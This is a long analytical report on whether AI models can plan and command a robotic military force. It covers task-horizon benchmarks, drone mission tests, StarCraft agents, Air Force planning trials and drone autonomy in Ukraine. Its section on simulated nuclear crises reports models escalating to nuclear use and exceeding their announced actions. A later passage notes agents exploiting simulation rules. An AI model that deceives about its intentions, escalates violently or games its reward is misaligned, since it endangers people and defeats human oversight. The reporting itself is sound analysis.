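The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the first step is to pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. METR then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

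$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $p(t)$ is the model's estimated chance of success, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. Setting $p(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

$$h_{80}=h\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

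For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, using METR's data as of 6 October 2026. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.41. On the same curve, the task length for 99 per cent success would be about 20 seconds. This extrapolation is rough, and METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Even so, the 12-hour figure would mislead anyone who needs a robot force to work nearly every time.

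In May 2026, METR reported a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. When it enlarged the set in January, METR (2026) noted that relatively few tasks were still too difficult for the latest models. If a model succeeds at almost every task, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent depends on a handful of long tasks or is longer than any task in the set.

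The shape of the curve is also open to question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

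A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again, or giving the job to another robot running the same model, would therefore help with only about a third of those tasks.

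The horizon also isn't the length of time a model can work unsupervised. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could do them in parallel. Similarly, holding the bridge for 48 hours isn't a 48-hour task if each hour's work is independent. It becomes a long task when earlier decisions affect later ones, for example when a poor charging schedule at midnight leaves too few charged quadcopters at dawn.

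METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model working on software can usually run a program, read the error message and try again, and the files don't change between its actions. A robot can't undo a fall from a bridge, and its battery drains while it waits for the model's next instruction. A 12-hour time horizon on software tasks is therefore some evidence that a model can keep track of a complicated job, but it can't be converted into hours of robot operation.

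METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding whether the bridge is "secure" also takes judgement, and no program can mark the answer.

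In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's benchmark suggests. He mainly criticizes forecasts based on time horizons. The company data and the benchmark measure different things, but METR itself has found that models do worse on messy tasks, so the benchmark plausibly overstates the length of the tasks they can complete in real research.

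### Learning a game without instructions

Unlike the formal planning tasks and METR's software tasks, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes without instructions. It consists of turn-based games that the models have never seen, and players must work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, which penalises trying everything until something works.

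The best models scored below 1 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general benchmark for AI agents that models had not yet saturated. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its actions. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. It lets the model carry notes forward, but the model has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work instead of reconstructing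 it from its notes.

This memory matters more than how long the model reasons. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter. That is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW also criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

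The 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9 per cent score is arguably more relevant to what a robot force could do, because the force's builders would use whatever memory features worked best. But they would need to keep those features running when the connection to the AI company's servers failed.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when run in the adapter at maximum reasoning effort. The people in the comparison came from a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill. Astra took notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order, using a compact shorthand it made up during the game.

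In a separate setup where Astra could also run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. A planner would have to do something similar at an unfamiliar bridge, but the game's patrols follow fixed rules, while a human enemy could adapt.

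ARC Prize says the games have a narrow format and do not represent the complexity of the real world. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, but at the bridge, a vehicle might get stuck on a muddy slope that it crossed an hour ago. And because the games are turn-based, nothing happens while the model is deciding.

### From instructions to missions

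Robots can do some fairly long household jobs, but often a person supplies the steps. In the kitchen and bedroom tests of π0.7, for example, the robot received three to six instructions in a row. A commander model would have to work out the steps from only the purpose of the job, which is harder.

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated drones. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, handles images as well as text.) Its benchmark, MissionBench, has 120 missions, such as reading a car's number plate, inspecting a burning ship, dropping a package beside a tent or following a road. The model receives a one-sentence instruction and, as in DroneCATS, uses the drone's latest pictures to choose each move until it declares the mission complete. It can make at most 50 moves on a patrol and 20 on any other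 mission.

The researchers tested 22 general-purpose models on 30 of the missions, three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a success rate of 34.8 per cent. Gemini Robotics 1.6 managed 32.2 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 only 3.3 and GPT-5.4 only 2. People who had to use the same interface as the models succeeded in 70 per cent of missions, and people who flew with a keyboard in 84.4 per cent:

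| Type of mission (number) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People, same interface | People, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting (17) | 48.0% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| Inspection (7) | 19.0% | 46.2% | 71.4% |
| Manipulation (3) | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Patrol (3) | 33.3% | 16.7% | 88.9% |
| All (30) | 34.8% | 70.0% | 84.4% |

Only two people were tested with the models' interface and three with the keyboard. There were also only three patrol missions, so Gemini's lead over people on them means very little. But the large difference between the two groups of people on patrols suggests that the models' interface makes some missions difficult. It shows only the last three pictures and requires a separate command for every movement.

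Most of these missions are also short. The median route is 93 metres, and the drone can cover a quarter of the straight-line distance to its destination in one move. The destination is usually at least partly visible at the start. So the models often failed at missions that a competent pilot could complete in a few well-chosen moves, which suggests they would struggle with an operation lasting two days.

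Poor visual perception explains only part of the models' difficulty with missions. Navaratnarajah and colleagues separately tested how well the models could locate the target in a single picture and estimate its distance. Accuracy at locating the target had a correlation of only 0.46 with progress on missions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the best distance estimates of all 22 models but still almost never completed a mission.

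Different models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 most often wandered or circled until it ran out of moves, while Gemini 3 Flash more often got near the target but then failed to complete the task. Some models declared success after a few moves, when the drone was still far from the target. In another type of error, a model reached the right animal, a rhino, but reported it as an elephant.

Collisions don't count as failures in the success rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit something on 4.3 per cent of its moves, compared with 0.1 per cent for people using the same interface. If collisions were independent, a ten-move mission at Gemini's rate would have about a 36 per cent chance of at least one collision, which might destroy a physical drone.

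Newer models may do much better. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Low scores can also become outdated quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. But even a perfect score on MissionBench would not show that a model can handle sensor noise, moving obstacles or an enemy, because the simulation has none of these.

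### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models are the wrong basis for planning. In his view, a planner needs a world model, something that predicts how the world will change if it takes a given action. It can then try out actions in its predictions before it tries them in reality. If $f$ is the world model and $C$ measures how bad an outcome is, the planner looks for the actions that solve

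$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} C(\hat s_{n+1}) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state before action $a_t$, and $\hat s_1$ is the state the planner starts from. LeCun argues that a system can't learn a good $f$ mainly from text, because text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. Children know that an unsupported cup will fall long before they read about gravity, because they have watched and handled objects. LeCun has proposed training systems on video instead, so that they learn to predict the important features of what comes next rather than every pixel.

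He has also argued that errors add up in a language model's answer, as they do over a long plan, because the model produces it one piece at a time.

The planning results are hard to reconcile with that second argument. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. If every step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the probability of getting them all right would be about 3 in 100 million. Many of the steps probably followed a repetitive pattern, and one success is weak evidence of reliability. But several models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, so their errors must be much rarer than LeCun's argument implies, or the models must catch many of them before they answer.

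ARC-AGI-3 also counts against a strong version of the world-model argument. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as "compact symbolic world models", which seems fair. Astra worked out rules nobody had given it, used them to predict the effects of its actions, and planned with those predictions. LeCun says a planner needs to do this, and Astra did it at least for games with a small number of exact rules.

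His argument about the physical world has held up much better. Knowing that a switch opens a door is different from predicting whether a wet slope will hold a vehicle or how a wrecked car will shift when a machine pulls on it. Astra's shorthand has no obvious way to represent such things. The drone results also fit his view, since models that could describe a scene often failed to steer the drone to the right place.

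But MissionBench doesn't show that a missing world model caused those failures. The limited memory and awkward controls also made the missions harder for people, and a model that stops too early may instead be bad at following instructions. A fairer test of LeCun's claim would compare a language model with a system that has a world model trained on video, using the same missions, controls and amount of memory.

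Engineers can also combine a language model with some visual prediction. π0.7, for example, uses its language-model backbone to understand what people want, and can also use generated pictures of how the scene should look after each step. These pictures give the robot some of the visual foresight that LeCun considers missing, but they are less than a full world model because they don't predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

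## Planning against an opponent

Unlike terrain, an enemy reacts to what the force is doing and hides things from it. The planner may know about six vehicles in the woods but not about ten more behind them. Some of what the planner sees will be fake. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that an AI camera once failed to detect US Marines who hid under cardboard boxes or posed as trees. In Ukraine, both armies have set out inflatable and plywood copies of weapons. Once the enemy has seen a plan succeed, it can prepare for the same plan the next night.

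### Why a fixed plan can be exploited

Suppose the armed vehicles can guard only one bank each night, and the enemy can attack only one. Flooding makes the north bank harder to attack. This table gives the force's chance of still holding the bridge in the morning, with invented numbers:

| | Enemy attacks north | Enemy attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard north | 90% | 30% |
| Guard south | 50% | 70% |

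Guarding the south every night raises the worst result from 30 per cent to 50. But an enemy that watches for a few nights will attack the north, and the force will then get that worst result every time.

A mixed strategy picks a bank at random, with fixed probabilities. If the force guards the north with probability $p$, its chance of holding the bridge is $90p + 50(1-p) = 50 + 40p$ per cent against an attack from the north, and $30p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 40p$ per cent against one from the south. When $p$ is 0.25, the force has a 60 per cent chance wherever the enemy attacks. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the enemy, as long as it can't find out which bank the force picked that night.

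The enemy can do the same calculation. If it attacks each bank half the time, it holds the force to 60 per cent whatever the force does. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every game with two players, a finite list of options and directly opposed interests has a value like this:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\; x^{\top}Ay \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\; x^{\top}Ay$$

Here $A$ is the payoff table, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their options.

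The mixed strategy is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If the enemy attacks the north every night out of habit, guarding the north would raise the force's chance to 90 per cent, while the mixed strategy still gives 60. To exploit such habits, a planner has to predict them, and a clever enemy can fake one. The planner also has to draw up the table, and the enemy may have boats that the table leaves out. If the planner is a publicly available model, the enemy could give its own copy the same situation and see which bank it tends to choose.

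### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In 2019 two narrow systems beat very strong human players at complicated war games with hidden information. AlphaStar, from Google's DeepMind, played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and commands an army that can include well over a hundred units. It first learned by imitating recorded human games. For the next 44 days, versions of AlphaStar played one another in a league, where some versions were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. This made the main versions less likely to rely on a plan that a single good counter-strategy could defeat. AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

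OpenAI Five controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions two games to none. It had trained for ten months, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game. Even then, it could use only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

None of this skill carried over to anything else. AlphaStar took in StarCraft units and produced StarCraft commands, and DeepMind trained a separate version for each of the game's three factions. When Dota 2's rules changed, OpenAI had to adapt its network and train it further. A system can practice a video game for thousands of years of game time, but nobody can fight millions of real battles to train a commander.

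Very strong AI players can still have weaknesses that their training never exposed. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had found. The Go program could beat any professional who played normally, but it was vulnerable to this unusual strategy, and an enemy in battle could also use unusual tactics.

### General-purpose models in StarCraft

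Researchers now test general-purpose models on StarCraft II, usually against the game's built-in AI. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists the AI's ten difficulty levels, from "Very Easy" to "Cheat Insane". The top three levels get unfair advantages such as extra vision or money, so level 7 is the hardest fair opponent.

Slow models struggle to keep up with the game in real time. In *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their matches, but the researchers paused the game while the models worked out their moves, and an enemy won't wait for them.

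*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the game in real time and divided the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra sets the strategy about once a minute, such as when to expand the economy and when to attack, and takes a median of 28 seconds each time. A much faster model called JEV picks the next action from a list of allowed ones in 0.42 seconds. Conventional code draws up the list and handles details such as where to put a building. The same arrangement of slow planner and fast controller helped with drones.

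The pair won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, then lost one at level 8. JEV alone failed to beat level 2 within 20 minutes. It needed 400 minerals for a second base but never had more than 335, because it kept buying cheaper things as soon as it could afford them. It also ordered six attacks and called off five of them within two seconds. In the games with Astra, the code saved minerals for a new base when the plan called for one, and kept the army on each order for a minimum time.

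Four wins are weak evidence, because a system that wins only half its games would win four in a row one time in 16. All the games used one map and one enemy faction. The later version also had a better interface, so Ma and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from Astra's planning.

The pair did much worse in small battles where the result depends on handling each unit well. It won 7 of 105, compared with 3 for JEV alone. The game waited for each decision in these battles, so latency doesn't explain the losses. Units often made the mistake of standing still under attack. In 930 cases, a unit had an enemy close by, time before its next shot and somewhere to retreat to, but it kept attacking in 794 of them and moved away in only 63. Units also kept trying to heal an ally that another unit was already healing.

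A small model can also play StarCraft well if researchers train it on the game. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters won 73 per cent of its games against the built-in AI at level 7. Astra reached that level without such training, which is more relevant to a force that may face a new kind of battle every week. But good human players routinely beat the built-in AI, which doesn't study its opponent between games. These results put general-purpose models far below what AlphaStar could do in 2019.

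### Writing plans for a human commander

Armies call a possible plan a course of action (COA), and a staff normally prepares several for the commander to choose from. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, used two versions of GPT-4 to write such plans for a battle like the one at the bridge. A force of 16 units has to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The battle ran on a modified StarCraft II map with tanks, infantry and aircraft.

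The model received excerpts from military doctrine and the position of every unit on both sides. It wrote a plan within seconds. The simulator played out the plan, and the game's own score measured how well it did. Goecks and Waytowich ran five plans from each version of the system ten times each. Without any human feedback, the text version averaged a higher score than earlier programs that had trained on the same battle, one of them for 112,000 simulated fights. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average.

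In some versions, a person supplied a good part of the plan. In the second round of feedback, they told the model to send only the scout to one bridge and to split the ground force into two groups, each heading for one enemy artillery unit. The GPT-4 plans lost more friendly units than any of the alternatives, perhaps because every unit had to follow its first order to the end, while the human expert could change orders throughout. The simulator has little randomness, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent results.

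The enemy in this test hid nothing and made no plans of its own. Its ground units moved to fixed positions and fired when someone came into range, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. So the test shows that an old general-purpose model could turn a map and a mission into workable orders, which is useful, but it measures almost none of the difficulty that a thinking opponent would add.

The US Air Force has run larger tests called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, in summer 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software for one decision, which weapon to use against a target that someone had already identified. The software took under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

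Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but that the software's plans weren't necessarily viable. In his example, it picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The software's speed also creates more work for whoever checks the plans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and a person spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one company's output.

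In DASH 3, held in September 2025, software tools and human teams produced whole courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams' plans. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

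The gap between the AI tools and the human planners is smaller than it looks. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, and one participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people tended to forget under pressure. But the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The 97 per cent figure is also only for the best of several tools, and the Air Force didn't publish comparable figures for the rest.

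Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out. The published ratings show whether the Air Force's evaluators judged a plan sound, but not how it performed against an enemy trying to defeat it.

It isn't clear whether DASH 3 tested general-purpose models, because the Air Force didn't name the companies or say what kind of software each one used. Henley mentions precautions against language models making things up, so some of the tools probably contained one. But a narrow optimiser given clean spreadsheets could also produce valid combinations of aircraft, fuel and routes very quickly, and the 97 per cent may have come from software of that kind.

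The experiments have since moved closer to real opposition. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent round in which veteran operators wrote the scenarios, the rules of engagement changed during play, and the work focused on game theory. It gives no accuracy figures. Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026) reports that a follow-on experiment in May 2026 again made decisions faster, but that the Air Force was still analysing the data in July.

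### Simulated nuclear crises

A commander who is good at beating an opponent can still have terrible judgement about when to fight, and research on language models in simulated crises is mostly about that judgement. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries and found that all five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and small changes in how the scenario was presented could affect their behaviour a lot.

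Payne, who works at King's College London, then ran a longer simulation with newer models. Two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's action, announces its own intended action, and then chooses its actual one. The options range from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides choose at the same time, as in the game of the two banks. Occasionally the simulation replaces a model's choice with a more violent one and tells only that model that it was an accident.

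The models played 21 games, three of them against copies of themselves. The win columns leave those three out:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Some of the models' behaviour looks like skill against an opponent. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which earned it trust. Once it reached the middle of the escalation scale, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had announced. Its opponents didn't adjust, even though they could see this record.

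The models were worse at acting on a warning they had noticed themselves. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline, and an accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had expected only conventional forces. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat and lost.

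The evidence on judgement is more worrying. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

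GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it timid. The difference matters for any machine commander because it may have to act by a deadline, as in the order at the bridge, which must be carried out by dawn.

We can't tell from these games how often a model would recommend such things to a real government. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. No humans played, so the win rates only compare the three models with one another. Two of the three were not their companies' strongest models even when he published.

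### Do simulations reward the right plans?

A simulation rewards whatever suits its rules. In the COA-GPT battle, a side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units destroyed. A tank that crosses, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed with its crew therefore earns ten points, while one that waits safely on the near bank earns none. The heavy losses in GPT-4's plans may have been sensible under that scoring. In Payne's simulation, a side could win the game with a nuclear strike. Software that can practise a great deal will also find unintended gaps in the rules. In 2019, agents that OpenAI had trained to play hide-and-seek learned to ride on top of boxes because the simulated physics allowed it.

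Armies train and assess human staffs in wargames and exercises because they can't start a war to test their officers. If simulation scores are evidence of ability for people, the scores of AI systems shouldn't be dismissed altogether. But officers also bring knowledge from outside the exercise. They know that a crew's death matters even if the scoring treats it as a fair trade, and that their superiors would criticize them for winning on points by destroying a bridge the army needed.

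People in exercises also often face other people, who can try something the designers never thought of. The general-purpose models in the StarCraft, COA-GPT and nuclear studies faced scripted opponents or other models. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform military wargames, so this difference may shrink. If AI ends up playing the enemy, officers and software could both become very good at beating the same simulated opponent.

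A harder test would set a model against a human team that could study its earlier games for habits, as the enemy does with the two banks. Even AlphaStar's 2019 games against people on StarCraft's public servers didn't test this, because it played anonymously so that opponents would treat it like any other player.

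## What military systems have done without human control

Drones in Ukraine face an enemy who studies how they behave and adapts, which the StarCraft and planning tests lacked. Both armies now use drones with some AI on board. What we can conclude about the AI depends on how much of the job people still did.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has studied both sides. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the situation in March 2025, based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* uses official documents, more than 150 Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. The other cases in this table are trials, demonstrations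 or software still in development, and much of what is public about them comes from whoever ran or built them:

| Case | What the machine decides | What people decide | Machines | Enemy interference | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance, Ukraine | How to steer the last part of the flight | The target and most of the route | Usually one per pilot | Yes | CSIS, from interviews |
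| Robot assault near Lyptsi, December 2024 | Little or nothing | What every machine does | Dozens | Yes | CSIS |
| Russia's V2U drone | Probably its route and target | When and where to launch it | One or a group | Yes | CSIS, from Ukrainian analysis |
| US dogfight trials, 2023 | All manoeuvres | When to take over | One AI-flown jet | A human pilot playing the enemy | The agency that ran them |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, November 2026 | Formation flying and combat manoeuvres | Use of weapons, under Air Force plans | At least two | No | Military press |
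| British swarm trials, 2026 | How to search, and what looks like a target | Whether to strike | Eight | No | Defence laboratory and press |
| Swedish test, 2026 | Which target to strike | The map it relied on | One | No | Press |
| Pentagon's fleet software | How to carry out a plain-language order | Goals, limits and priorities | A mixed fleet | Results not yet published | Pentagon |
| Scout AI, February 2026 | The plan, each machine's orders and the strike | The mission | One vehicle and several drones | No | Manufacturer and press |

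In none of these cases did software direct a large force against a real enemy. At Lyptsi, dozens of robots fought soldiers, but people controlled them remotely. In the trials, software made more of the decisions, but it controlled only a few machines, and nobody was shooting at them. The V2U is the most likely example of a machine choosing its own targets in combat, but sources disagree about whether it does.

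### Partial autonomy in Ukraine

Most drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a person flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut that link just before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target, and software follows it in the video and keeps steering towards it if the link fails.

CSIS reports that AI navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. These claims are consistent, because if each drone succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a hit takes $1/p$ drones on average, or about 8 at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But both claims probably come from the same interviews, and some interviewees make the software, so the claims' agreement isn't independent confirmation.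 The strikes also aren't very precise, as Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular part of the target.

Under the US directive these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Their software is also very narrow. According to Steckler, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so they can run on cheap chips, and one company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. He notes that American weapons have had terminal guidance and automatic target recognition for decades, and that only the price and scale are new.

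The scale was still modest in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The software mostly replaced a pilot's skill. CSIS says people can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

The assault near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, looked much more like a robot army. Ukraine sent in dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones without any infantry. Some vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while the drones supported them. The robots destroyed the Russian positions, and those that survived went back behind Ukrainian lines. This is good evidence that a mixed robot force can be useful in battle, but it shows almost nothing about AI because people operated the machines remotely. At the time, Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation on ground vehicles.

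Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, Operation Spiderweb, was bigger and also used some AI. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the attack as swarm-like and mentions its machine vision and autopilot software. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones and as many operators as drones. RUSI concludes that neither side has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and it describes current swarm technology as one operator with several platforms.

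### Do any drones fight without a pilot?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, found in August 2026 that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". He writes that all unmanned systems in the war need at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Swarms are immature and also have at least one pilot in control. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". His statement is somewhat more credible because his company would benefit if people believed the opposite.

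Steckler compares this with self-driving cars. The latest dataset from Waymo, the robotaxi company, contains more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and the company still relies on remote staff to help cars through difficult situations. No military has comparable data for a battlefield it hasn't fought on.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI Committee, claims in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025) that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links or even instructions. He warns that Western forces will fall behind unless they do the same.

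The V2U supports part of this claim. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no communication parts that would let an operator control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions. A missing radio is weak evidence of autonomy by itself, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. But CSIS also cites behaviour in combat, including flight through jamming, independent selection of targets, and groups of drones that seem to coordinate using visual markings. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which would make Steckler's "all" too strong.

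Unlike CSIS, Felix Choussat of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, calls the V2U semi-autonomous, in an essay otherwise about how close autonomous weapons are. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has to judge what the drones can do from wreckage and from watching them fly. Even CSIS claims only that some Russian drones can work independently at the front, not that Russia has comprehensive autonomy. Working independently doesn't include most of what commanding a force involves, such as deciding what the drones are for and changing the plan when it fails.

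There is less support for the rest of Goncharuk's claim. He doesn't name a Russian or Chinese system that works without instructions. Later in the same article, he expects people to keep setting the goals for such systems for the next few years, and treats machines that choose their own missions as something to aim for within five years. He also runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones, which gives him a reason to want governments to buy more of them. Russia has probably built a drone that can find and attack a target after launch without a communications link. A machine that needs no instructions would be a much bigger step, and the public evidence doesn't show that one exists.

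### AI-flown combat aircraft

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested AI in mock air combat. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The program received exact information about where its opponent was, which a pilot in a real fight wouldn't have. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA did not publish who won, but it said the safety pilots on board the X-62A didn't need to take over during the dogfights.

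Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, makes autonomy software called Hivemind. In November 2026, Hivemind flew Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jets flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

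This matters more for a robot army than another dogfight would, because the aircraft had to act as a group. But it was a first demonstration, and it provides little evidence of how often the system would work or what the formation would do after losing an aircraft. The sky is also simpler for a robot than the ground. An aircraft at altitude has almost nothing to hit and far fewer kinds of object to tell apart than a vehicle on the east ramp of the bridge, where a van full of civilians may look much like a van full of soldiers.

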